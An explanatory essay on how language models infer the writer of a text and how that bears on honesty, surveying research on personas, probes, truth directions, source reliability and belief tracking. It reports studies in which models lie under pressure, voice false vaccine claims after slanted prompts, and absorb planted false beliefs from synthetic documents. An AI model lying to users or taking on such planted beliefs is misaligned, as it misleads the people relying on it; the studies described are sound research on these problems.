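# How Language Models Track Who Is Speaking, and What That Means for Their Honesty

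## Why a language model has to work out who is speaking

A large language model learns from text by many writers, who often disagree. It is trained to predict how a passage continues, which depends on who wrote it. To predict well, the model needs to estimate who is writing and what that writer believes. This is called speaker inference, where the speaker is the person or character whose words the text presents. Speaker inference matters for honesty because a model that can continue anyone's text can express anyone's beliefs, including false ones.

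The likely answer to "Are vaccines safe?" depends on who is writing. In a clinic's leaflet, the question is likely to be followed by a statement that serious side effects are rare and that the benefits outweigh them. If it is the title of a thread on a conspiracy forum, under two posts about a cover-up, it probably leads to a story about poison. A model that predicted the same continuation for both would get one of them wrong. The story about poison is false, but it is still the right prediction of what a forum user would write. *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar pair of examples: the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention on the studies that suggest COVID vaccines are safe, and the site InfoWars on contaminants in the shots that supposedly trigger cancer.

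### Predicting text by many authors

A language model works one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If the text could come from several kinds of writer, the ideal prediction is a weighted average over them:

P(next token | text) = Σ P(writer | text) × P(next token | writer, text)

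Training favours networks that approximate this sum, though nobody programs it in. Some invented numbers show how much the first factor matters. Suppose nine in ten passages that raise the vaccine question come from mainstream writers, who answer "safe" 95% of the time, and the rest come from forum writers, who answer "dangerous" 95% of the time. A predictor that ignores the writer gives "dangerous" a probability of 0.14 in every passage. If a passage contains a phrase that is a hundred times as common among forum writers, the odds shift from 9 to 1 for a mainstream writer to 100 to 9 for a forum writer, and the probability of "dangerous" rises to about 0.88. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, so on a forum post that says "dangerous", the penalty falls from 1.97 to 0.13.

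GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, could give different answers to the same question depending on the text before it. In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) asked it whether QAnon was really a military intelligence official. When they asked plainly, the model answered that there was no evidence for it. When they first gave it three question-and-answer pairs written in a believer's voice, it answered yes. In the slanted run they also asked about vaccines, and the model advised against them, falsely claiming that they serve to sterilise people. They never asked the vaccine question plainly, so only the QAnon answers can be compared. These are single transcripts, and they don't show how often the model gave each answer.

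*TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around popular misconceptions, uses the term "imitative falsehoods" for false answers that the training objective encourages. Larger models did worse on it at the time, as one would expect if they were getting better at predicting what mistaken people write. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that this trend later reversed with still larger models.

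Ordinary training does not systematically label documents with their source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web domain above it for the first 90% of training and left it out for the rest. They then gave the model, which had 1.6 billion parameters, a set of common-sense questions under different addresses. It scored 60.9 under the address of the trivia site factmonster.com, 53.6 under that of the message board 4chan, and 54.7 with no address. Only the address changed, so it accounts for the 7.3-point gap between the two sites. In a model with ordinary training, addresses that the researchers invented to suit each task raised the average over ten tasks only from 55.7 to 55.8, though a Wikipedia address did make the text that both models generated less toxic. A standard model seems to get most of its evidence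 about the writer from the writing itself.

### Agent models, simulators and role-play

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) gave the clearest early statement of the idea that a text predictor must model writers. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single, unnamed author. Andreas generated 10,000 such articles of ten propositions each and trained a small network on them.

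Most of the articles that the network then produced were individually coherent, though they contradicted one another. Of these articles, 31% fitted an A-type author, 33% a B-type author, and 36% only an O-type author. A simple classifier could predict the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article. When Andreas started the network from the average state for A-type articles, it produced A-type propositions 89% of the time. So the network had inferred the author's type without being given labels, and its representation of that type steered what it wrote.

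Andreas also concluded that when a model learns from people with incompatible beliefs, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to have a belief about any given proposition. Beliefs exist only for the individual writers it models. The toy case makes this look more inevitable than it may be, because nothing in the invented world favours A over B. Real text is less symmetrical. Joshi and colleagues argue that truthful writers share recognisable features. If so, a network could learn something about truth by learning about writers.

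In *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus (2022) makes a similar point, calling the trained network a simulator and the characters in its text simulacra. janus compares the network to a law of physics and the characters to the things that move under that law. A network can produce a character who wants something without sharing that goal, just as a law of physics doesn't share the goals of the animals that obey it. On this account, training makes the network realistic but not necessarily correct, because a faithful prediction of people includes their mistakes.

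Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, preferred the language of theatre, and of improvised theatre in particular, because the model does not settle on a part in advance. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, questions it for a while, and then asks it to reveal the object. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. The model never chose one object, and each answer only narrowed the set of candidates. They think the same holds for the character the model is playing. They also argue that a chatbot has no authentic voice beneath the roles it plays.

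### From base model to Assistant

Shanahan and colleagues were thinking of base models, which have learned only to predict text, and they thought it unclear how far their picture still holds after further training. This further training, called post-training, turns a base model into an assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) describes the usual stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Later stages optimise it for human or AI preferences, for instance by teaching it to prefer the better of two candidate answers.

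These dialogues have a fixed layout, the chat template, which uses markers to label each message as system (the developer's instructions), user or Assistant. When someone sends a question, the software adds the marker that opens the Assistant's turn, and the network predicts what follows. The Assistant is the character who speaks in these turns. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) strictly distinguish this character from the network that produces its lines. They think it is sensible to speak of the character's beliefs and values, but risky to speak of the network's. The title refers to their hypothesis that post-training mainly selects and refines one persona among the many that a base model can voice. The template marks whose turn it is, but it doesn't specify what sort of character the Assistant is or what that character believes.

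Post-training has made models' answers about vaccines much harder to change. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports a test of six current systems with users who described themselves at one of five levels, from strongly sceptical of vaccine safety to strongly accepting of the evidence. An AI judge scored the answers from 0 (anti-vaccine) to 10 (the consensus position). Five of the six systems kept to the consensus regardless of who was asking. When the user gave no identity, GPT, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma averaged between 9.62 and 10.00, and Claude averaged 8.44, though Claude averaged at least 9.87 for every stated identity. Unlike the GPT-3 test, this one varied what users said about themselves, and a model that gives a sceptic the consensus view might still write a convincing forum post if asked.

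An assistant also has to handle text from several sources at once, such as web pages, the user's claims and its own earlier turns. Psychologists have studied two abilities that help people manage similar mixtures. Epistemic vigilance is judging whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning before believing them. The comparable ability in a model is judging how much to trust documents, websites and users. Source monitoring is remembering where a piece of information came from. Its counterpart in a model is distinguishing words it generated from words someone else put into the conversation.

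### What a probe can show

A model's answers give only indirect evidence of whether the network represents the speaker, so researchers examine its internal activations, the numbers it computes at every layer for every token position. The activations at one position can depend on earlier positions but not on later ones. Whatever the network extracts from a document must therefore pass through the positions after the document, including the template's markers, before it can affect the answer.

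A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from these activations. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the writer is A-type, it usually has the form

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and the weights w and the offset b come from labelled examples. Andreas's 98% is a result of this kind, although with three types of author to tell apart.

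High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activations. It does not show that the network uses it, a point on which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, are firm. The information may be left over from earlier processing, or the probe may have picked up something that merely goes along with the property. Low accuracy settles little either, since a more flexible probe might have succeeded. One check is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and see how much worse it does. A more direct check is to remove the probe's direction from the activations,

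h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

and watch what happens to the model's behaviour. If the behaviour changes, that is evidence that the information mattered, provided the removal has not damaged anything else. If nothing changes, the network may simply hold the same information in a second place.

Laubrock gave German texts to six base models and their post-trained versions and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Probes separated human from AI texts well, but the models' own answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers somewhat worse on average. With negated statements, probes could read the truth almost perfectly in every model. Several base models failed to use it in their answers, but post-training largely fixed this. A probe that finds the truth inside a network is therefore weak evidence about what the model will say.

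### Accuracy, honesty and whose belief counts

A statement is accurate if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what its speaker believes. Shanahan and colleagues describe an honest error in which a model whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup names France, the 2018 winners, as the current champions. They suggest identifying such errors by regenerating the answer, which should stay much the same each time, whereas a purely invented answer will vary.

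The blog Skeptophilia retells the ending of Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", in which a prisoner tells a lie that happens to be true. Pablo Ibbieta tells his captors that Ramón Gris is in a cemetery, though he believes Gris is hiding elsewhere. But Gris has since moved to the cemetery, and they find him there and shoot him. Pablo's statement was dishonest even though it was accurate. It would not count as a lie under a dictionary definition that requires a false statement, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* rejects that definition as too narrow because of this requirement.

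Ren and colleagues make the same distinction in their test. A model is inaccurate when its belief is false, and it lies when its statement differs from its belief and it intends the listener to accept the statement. Across 27 models, those trained with more compute tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.87) but, if anything, lied more under pressure (the correlation between compute and honesty was −0.60).

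All of this assumes that we can say whose belief B is. This is rarely a problem with a person, because listeners can usually tell when someone is reciting another person's lines. But a language model can voice the clinic, the forum and the Assistant within one conversation. For its words to count as honest, must they match the belief of the network, the Assistant, or whichever speaker it is voicing at the time?

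Shanahan and colleagues would say that the belief about France belongs to the well-informed person of 2018 whom the network is playing, and that the network itself does not literally believe anything about France. This is a natural reading of the football case, but it is awkward for the vaccine case, because it makes the forum's answer honest as long as the imagined poster believes it. If honesty instead means matching what the network believes, the difficulty is that, as Andreas argues, the network may have no belief to match. Ren and colleagues avoid the dispute by defining the model's belief as whatever it answers when nobody is pressing it to lie, provided it answers related questions consistently. For a chat model, that is in practice the Assistant's answer to a neutral question, though the definition leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to that answer.

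## How a model infers the writer, and the writer's reliability, from text

A network can voice a speaker's beliefs only after it has worked out, at least roughly, who the speaker is. In the weighted average over possible writers, each writer's weight is P(writer | text). Bayes' rule supplies this weight by comparing how well each possible writer explains the text so far:

P(writer | text) = P(writer) × P(text | writer) / Σ P(writer′) × P(text | writer′)

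Here P(writer) is the share of each type of writer before the model has seen any of the text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of the people who write about a subject are careful and 30% are conspiracists. The text opens with a loaded question, such as why the government is hiding what vaccines do. Careful writers produce a question like that 2% of the time, and conspiracists 20%. Multiplying each share by its rate gives 0.7 × 0.02 = 0.014 and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so the share of careful writers falls from 0.7 to 0.014 / (0.014 + 0.06), or about 0.19.

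If careful writers answer truthfully 95% of the time and conspiracists 20%, then before the question the chance of a true answer was 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2, or about 0.73. After the question it is 0.19 × 0.95 + 0.81 × 0.2, or about 0.34. The question lowers this chance without changing the model's information about vaccines. The calculation assumes that the question and the answer come from the same kind of writer, as they often do on a forum. A chat template attributes them to different speakers, and if a model kept those speakers fully separate, this inference would not make its answers to loaded questions less truthful.

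A model can infer the writer only if its activations contain information about them. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to identify the writer using 2,157 articles by 13 writers for the Guardian newspaper. Probes on the later layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model identified the writer of every held-out article from the activations after at most 100 tokens. Fan and colleagues consider this an easy task. Journalists tend to have regular subjects, so the probes may have relied on topic as much as on style.

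### Do truthful writers form a group?

A model needs more than a writer's identity to predict how reliable that writer will be on a new subject. Joshi and colleagues proposed in 2023 that models make this prediction by grouping writers. They assumed that a persona, or kind of writer, gives rise to individual writers, who each produce text that fits their own beliefs and style. If truthful writers share features, such as a formal tone or agreement with certain facts, a model can use those features to place a new writer in the truthful group and expect true statements on other subjects. The researchers defined truthful text as text that agrees with what most experts in a field accept, and untruthful text as plausible errors that occur in the training data. The second definition excludes anything the model makes up itself.

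The researchers tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model built on Meta's Llama, using questions from TruthfulQA. Alpaca answered each question, and a second model judged whether the answer was truthful. The researchers then trained linear probes to predict that judgment from activations recorded before Alpaca had written any of its answer. The best probe, at layer 17, reached an F1 score of about 65% over 20 random splits of the questions. F1 combines how often a classifier's positive predictions are right with what share of the real positives it finds. Probes on the fixed instruction before each question did no better than guessing, and the score rose as Alpaca read more of the question.

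So the question alone carries some information about whether Alpaca's answer will be true. Alpaca may have inferred from the question that the writer is unreliable. Or the probe may have detected that the question was hard for Alpaca, which would predict a wrong answer without any inference about writers. Joshi and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this second explanation, in which the probe only learns which topics Alpaca is good at, by showing that the probe beat guessing within five of the six largest question categories.

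In their second experiment, Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca on true answers to 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, and its truthfulness on the rest rose from 39% to 74%. The questions are factually unrelated. For example, learning that blood type has no influence on personality doesn't help anyone decide whether a single day's weather reflects the climate. Fine-tuning on false answers lowered truthfulness to 10%. Using 20% of the questions worked as well as using 80%, which suggests that the model was adjusting something it already had. As a control, they fine-tuned on questions from TriviaQA and MS MARCO, ordinary question-answering datasets without common false answers, and found no improvement.

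| Fine-tuning data | TruthfulQA, model as judge | TruthfulQA, human judges | Other misconceptions, human judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
| True answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| False answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| TriviaQA | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |
| MS MARCO | 37.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% |

Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Alpaca may simply have learned to deny whatever a question assumes, since many TruthfulQA questions contain false presuppositions and "no" is often the right answer. Truthfulness also improved on whole categories of question held out of training, such as superstitions and conspiracies, but those questions have the same form as the others, so the same shortcut would work on them. The last column of the table is a better check, because it comes from a separate set of 83 questions. Training on true answers brought a gain of only five points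 there, with margins of error of about ten points either way. The drop after training on false answers was clearly larger than chance would explain, but a model that had learned to agree with every popular myth would probably show it too.

A third experiment tested whether a group of truthful writers is necessary. The researchers trained a small network from scratch on equations by artificial writers. A letter at the start of each equation named its writer, and each operator symbol had two readings, such as addition and subtraction. The researchers picked one reading at random as the true one, so truth in this world is only the reading that the truthful writers use. In one version, writers A and B used the true reading of every operator at least 80% of the time, while C and D used it at most 20% of the time. In the other version, each writer was truthful about a different set of operators.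 Probes trained on half of the operators predicted truthfulness on the other half better in the first version than in the second, where their results varied widely.

In a further test, some writers never used the fourth operator during training. When the data contained a group of truthful writers, the network used the true reading of that operator for writers who had been truthful about the other three, and the false reading for those who had been untruthful. Without such a group, it used the false reading even for the most truthful writer, because the closest match in the training data used the false reading.

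Probes could also recover both answers from the network just before it wrote either one. For the most truthful writer, they recovered the true answer 100% of the time and the false answer 79% of the time, compared with 46% and 24% for unrelated control answers. The network seems to compute both answers and then select one based on the writer. Joshi and colleagues suggest that this may be why fine-tuning improves truthfulness so easily, since it only has to change which answer the network selects. But the toy world helps the network by naming the writer and by making the false answer exactly as easy to compute as the true one.

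### Truth without recognisable writers

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offered a rival account that does not depend on the style of truthful writers. They assume that true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. A model that detects one falsehood should then predict more. In the example with 70% careful writers, a single false statement lowers the probability that the writer is careful from 0.70 to 0.13, and the probability that the next statement is true from 0.73 to 0.30, even without a loaded question.

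To test whether falsehoods cluster, the researchers used 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each mention of an event. About 2.1% of the mentions were labelled "certainly false", and two mentions from the same article both had that label about twice as often as chance would predict (0.0009 against 0.00044). This is weaker support for the assumption than it appears, because such labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened. An accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as false.

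Their toy data consist of sequences x y x′ y′, in which x and x′ are subjects, such as "the capital city of France", and y and y′ are the answers. With probability ρ both answers are correct, and otherwise both are random. The first answer therefore shows whether to expect a correct second one. If there are very many possible answers, a network that keeps track of this lowers its average loss on y′ by

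H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits. That is a full bit when half of the sequences are true, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Even at 99%, a one-layer network learned to do it. It memorised the correct answers within about 1,000 batches of training. After about 7,500 batches it abruptly developed a truth direction, a direction in its activations along which true and false statements separate. It did so by comparison. The network looks up the answer it has stored for x and subtracts the answer it has just read. If the two match, they largely cancel. If they don't, both remain, and the vector of activations is longer. In the simplified case that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse mathematically, the squared length is smaller after a correct answer by

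2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂

where β₁ and β₂ are the weights with which the network adds the stored answer and subtracts the one it read, and α₁ and α₂ are the corresponding weights for the subjects that belong to those answers. A standard normalisation step then rescales every vector to the same length. After a true pair there is less left over to share that length, so the stored answer for x′ stands out more. The network predicts y′ confidently after a truth and hesitantly after a falsehood. When the researchers trained all of the network's parameters on true sequences only, no truth direction appeared.

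Something similar happens in a real model. Ravfogel and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B unfinished sentences about which language a person speaks. The probability of the right word was 4.55 times lower after two false sentences of this kind than after two true ones. Adding the difference between the average "true" and average "false" activations to the model's activations tended to raise that probability, even when the preceding sentences were false.

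The two accounts overlap. Ravfogel and colleagues describe theirs as a simple way to quantify the persona hypothesis, and a hidden switch between true and false is a mixture over two kinds of writer. The accounts differ on what evidence a model uses. For Joshi and colleagues, a model can infer from tone that a writer is unreliable before there is any fact to check. In Ravfogel's toy world, the model must already know some facts and catch the writer in an error. TruthfulQA can't settle which is right, because a question with a false presupposition already contains an error to catch. Joshi and colleagues think their probe may have picked up either style or false presuppositions. Ravfogel's mechanism would also mistake a sufficiently popular misconception for the truth, because it treats the answer that the training data most often pair with a subject as the correct one.

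Models may develop some preference for correct answers without inferring anything about the writers. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained networks on maths problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, with no hint of who wrote either. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the total probability of all possible errors. A network that only reproduced the training frequencies would give the correct solution 50%. When the errors were random, a network with 86 million parameters gave it 59.0%, while smaller networks showed no preference.

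When every error on a given type of problem followed the same false rule, models of every size showed no preference for the correct solution. They chose it between 43.5% and 48.8% of the time, and closer to 50% when the solutions were equally long. They did slightly prefer the correct solution to one false rule of a different design. Krestnikov had suspected that networks favour whatever is easier to compress, but two experiments designed to show this failed to do so. Scattered mistakes still seem easier to discount than a consistent false system. A conspiracy theory is more like the consistent system, so a model probably does need some idea of who is writing to distinguish it from the consensus view.

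### Learning which sources to learn from

In these experiments, a writer's reliability affects what a model predicts next. It could also affect what the model retains. Each training document changes the model's weights a little, and the weights might come to change more in response to some sources than to others.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this on Pythia, an openly available base model with 2.8 billion parameters. They took 4,000 famous people, wrote six questions about each, and replaced most of the names with random aliases. They used short definitions to tell the model which alias stood for whom. Each definition began with a tag, which was a random six-character string. For example, with "qwerty" as the tag, "qwerty xyz Cleopatra" would mean that xyz is Cleopatra.

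In the first stage, the model trained on definitions of aliases, together with questions and answers about those aliases. Each definition carried one of two tags, and definitions were always right under one tag and always wrong under the other. If a right definition identified xyz as Cleopatra, for example, the answer to what xyz did was "queen". The tags were meaningless, so the model could learn which was reliable only from whether the definitions matched the answers. In the second stage, the model trained only on new definitions, which used both tags and covered new aliases and new people. The researchers then asked it about the new aliases.

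The model answered better when the new definition had carried the reliable tag. The difference was small but statistically significant over 20 runs, each with new tags, new aliases and a new division of the people. It disappeared when the first stage made the tags uninformative. In the first stage itself, when the tags were 95% dependable, the model absorbed the reliable tag's occasional wrong definitions more than the unreliable tag's occasional right ones, even though the answers in its training data contradicted the wrong definitions and supported the right ones.

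The effect first became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. Part of that increase may come from larger models' broader general knowledge, because detecting that a definition involving Socrates is wrong requires some information about him. Krasheninnikov and colleagues also found the effect in Llama 2 7B, and a weak form of it in a tiny network trained from scratch on number puzzles.

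In the two-stage version, the results look more like learned distrust of the bad source than learned trust in the good one. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions under a third tag, which it had never seen before the second stage, than under the reliable tag. They could not explain this result, and the order reversed when they merged the two stages into one.

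It is also unclear why the tags should matter in the second stage, which contains no questions and so gives the model no reward for treating them differently. The researchers' main suggestion concerns the direction of the weight updates. In plain gradient descent, a small training step on a definition changes the loss on a related question by about

ΔL(question) ≈ −η ∇L(definition) · ∇L(question)

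where η is the size of the step and each gradient ∇L is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured this for new definitions while the model was still in the first stage. The gradients of definitions and their questions were indeed more similar under the reliable tag. That helps to explain how the effect operates, but they could not say what makes the gradients line up in the first place.

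*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) explains such findings as a kind of inference, in which a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains the answers seen in training. On this view, the model has in effect learned that one tag means "true" and the other "false". Krasheninnikov and colleagues find this kind of reading illuminating but doubt that it would have predicted their results. They also tried the words "is" and "is not" as tags, without the first stage. The model absorbed the "is" definitions better than the "is not" ones when the questions asked for names, but not when they asked about things such as where the person had lived. If the effect depended only on understanding a tag as true or false, words with those meanings should have worked more consistently.

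### Source labels on ordinary documents

Real documents come with a web address, which is something like a tag. Gao and colleagues found that models trained with these addresses also learned more from the same amount of text. After 160 billion tokens, their 1.6-billion-parameter model averaged 56.7 over ten tasks, compared with 55.7 for a model trained without addresses, which needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. They found gains at four sizes, from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, with a single training run for each.

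Gao and colleagues leave open whether their model learned to favour useful sources or merely organised its material better. The average stayed at 56.7 when they replaced every address with a random string, and fell to 56.2 when they kept only endings such as "org". A random string shows which documents belong together but has no connection to anything the model reads about the site elsewhere. The model could still learn during training to associate a string with reliable or unreliable text, as happened with the tags in the Pythia experiment.

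Fan and colleagues compared several kinds of label. With full web addresses, or with finely graded scores for educational quality, their model needed only 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary one trained on 100 billion. When they rounded the quality scores to three levels, the benefit disappeared. This may mean that a rough sense of which sources are good isn't enough, but the training text had already passed a quality filter, so the levels differed little. Giving the model both the address and the fine-grained score helped early in training but made no difference by the end.

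Training with labels can also weaken a model's ability to infer the source of unlabeled text. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained networks on strings of symbols from artificial grammars. Each string came from one of 32 grammars, defined by five two-way choices, and in some runs half of the training strings carried labels that revealed these choices. Given the first five symbols of an unlabeled string, networks trained without labels completed it grammatically 81% of the time, while networks trained with full labels never did. Probes on the networks trained with full labels could identify the grammar no better than chance. Given 25 symbols, the two kinds of network performed about equally well, at 82% and 83%.

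The networks trained with labels had apparently relied on them and never learned to infer as much as they could from a few symbols. Users' questions are often short, so the same weakness could matter in a chat model. Ending the training without addresses, as Gao and colleagues did, may help. However, Higuchi's networks saw unlabelled strings half of the time and still did badly on short prompts.

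### Warning labels in a large model

None of these models is large by current standards. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training, believe false claims. For each claim, they generated 40,000 supporting documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, and trained the model on these along with 40,000 ordinary web pages. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Another AI model then judged whether the trained model's answers fitted the false claim or the truth.

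Warnings did little to reduce the model's belief in plausible false claims, although they should have if the model discounted unreliable sources. The researchers put a notice at the top of every document saying it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another version, the notice also listed which parts were false. The warnings weakened belief only in claims that contradict basic science or history, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law. The model had learned from the documents even though, when asked, it easily recognised that they were untrustworthy.

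This doesn't directly contradict the Pythia result, because the training data differed. Pythia had trained on questions about some 1,000 people for whom the unreliable tag's definitions were wrong, whereas nothing else in Slocum's training data backed up the warnings that the documents were false. The number of documents may also matter, since Slocum's model trained on 40,000 texts supporting a single claim and Pythia on one definition per alias. Still, a model can evidently understand a warning and learn from the text beneath it anyway, so the Pythia effect may not carry over to explicit warnings in a model of this size.

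Slocum and colleagues found a way to keep the model from adopting the false claims. They turned the material into chats that opened with an instruction to pretend the claim was true. When they later questioned the model without that instruction, it did not express the false belief. Placing the same instruction above ordinary documents reduced belief but did not eliminate it. They think the chats probably changed how the model plays a part without changing its usual truthful character. If so, framing a text as pretence protects the Assistant's later answers better than warning that the text is false.

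## How a model keeps a character's beliefs apart from the facts

Characters in a story can believe different things about the same object, and some of them may be wrong. Psychologists test whether children can keep track of such beliefs with the false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In one version, a boy named Maxi leaves his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. A child who understands the story will say that the chocolate is in the green cupboard but that Maxi thinks it is in the blue one.

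To answer both questions, a model needs both locations and some way to tell which one matches Maxi's belief. It could keep a record of what each character believes and update Maxi's only when he sees something happen. Or it could store the events and who saw them, then work out Maxi's belief when asked. But a model could also get the right answer with a shortcut, such as always naming the first cupboard.

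Models' answers alone have not settled whether they keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes two early experiments that support opposite conclusions. Michal Kosinski tested GPT-4 on 40 newly written stories, which it could not have memorised, and it solved about as many as six-year-olds do. Tomer Ullman made small changes to such stories. In one original, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered as if the character were fooled.

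### Two points of view in one network

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, looked for the two points of view inside Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model. In one of their stories, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version and misses it in the other. The researchers followed the story with a statement, such as "The pitcher contains oat milk," and labelled it twice, once for whether Noor would think it true and once for whether an all-knowing observer would. The labels differ when Noor misses the swap.

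They then trained a linear probe on each of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from one token position to another. The probes could predict the observer's view from many heads. Probes on most heads predicted Noor's view no better than chance, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Both views could be predicted from some heads.

To find out whether the model used this information, the researchers steered it. They took the direction that a probe associated with "true for the character, false for the observer" and added it to the output of the most informative heads:

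x′ = x + ασθ

where x is a head's output, θ is the direction, σ is how much the output normally varies along it, and α sets the strength. The model then chose between two answers about what the character believed.

| Model | Steering | Character saw the change | Character missed it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Mistral-7B | Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
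| Mistral-7B | Character true, observer false | 85% | 66% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-7B | None | 73% | 47% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Random direction | 72% | 49% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-7B | Character true, observer false | 63% | 74% | 38% |

The last column shows how often a model got both versions of a story right. It is the most informative column because a model that only became more willing to call characters mistaken would gain on one version and lose on the other. Mistral got both right much more often, so steering seems to have made it better at telling the two versions apart. DeepSeek hardly improved on this measure, and most of its gain on false beliefs may be a shift towards one kind of answer.

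In Mistral, strengthening the character's view alone had no effect, but weakening the observer's view raised accuracy on false beliefs from 33% to 49%. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the facts of the story were overriding the character's belief. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes related findings. Representations of other people's beliefs became more reliable with model size and instruction tuning, but they still changed with irrelevant details of the prompt. Representations of the all-knowing view were much more stable.

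### How a network looks up a belief

Probes and steering show that the information is present and affects the answer, but they don't show how the network gets from the story to the answer. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traces that process in three chat models: Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B. The test stories are very simple. In one, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. The prompt explains that characters know only what they did or saw, and that the right answer is "unknown" if a character has no belief about what a container holds.

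The account depends on how attention works. At each token t, an attention head computes a query, q, and compares it with a key, k, at each earlier token s. The weight it gives to the earlier token is

weight(t → s) ∝ exp(q_t · k_s / √d)

where d is the length of these vectors. The head then copies information mainly from the tokens with the highest weights. In what Prakash and colleagues call a lookback, the network puts two copies of an identifier in different places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside information that may be needed later, the payload. The other, the pointer, goes to a later token. When pointer and address match, attention fetches the payload. It works rather like a cloakroom ticket, with one half pinned to the coat and the other in the owner's pocket.

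If the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, Llama-3-70B goes through these steps:

1. It gives each character, object and drink an ordering identifier. Bob, the bottle and the beer are each the first of their kind, and Carla, the cup and the coffee are each the second. These identifiers appear at the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34.
2. It copies the identifiers for Carla and the cup to the word "coffee", where they form an address. The payload is coffee's own identifier, "second drink". The question brings another copy of Carla's and the cup's identifiers to the final token. This pointer matches the address and fetches "second drink". Prakash and colleagues call this the binding lookback.
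3. "Second drink" now serves as a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56 it matches a copy stored at "coffee" and fetches the word. This is the answer lookback.

So for about 18 layers, the final token carries something like "the second drink" instead of "coffee". The researchers confirmed this by running the model on a second story, with the characters in reverse order and new drinks, so that Carla came first and her cup held tea. They then copied the final token's activations from that run into the run on the first story. When they copied activations from after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, as expected if the answer had already reached the final token. When they copied them from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which was the wrong answer in the first story and did not appear in the second. TheMODEL answered "beer" because the copied pointer meant "first drink",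 and beer was the first drink in the first story.

A simpler theory, in which the network just carries the name of the drink forward, would not predict "beer". Other swaps also matched the account's predictions. Swapping the activations at the two drink words in layers 33 to 38 made the model give the other drink. Swapping the identifiers at the characters and objects had the same effect only when the researchers held the drink words' activations fixed, because otherwise the address and the pointer changed together and still matched.

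A third lookback handles stories in which one character can see another. If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla, the network creates an identifier for that sentence and later uses it to fetch information about Carla, probably her ordering identifier. To locate this step, the researchers copied activations from a story in which Bob could see Carla into one in which he couldn't. Copying only the activations for the sentence about who sees whom worked in layers 10 to 23, and copying only those for the question and answer tokens worked after layer 31. Between those ranges, the change worked only when both sets were copied together. This is expected if the network uses a lookback, because changing one copy of the identifier leaves it unmatched with the other.

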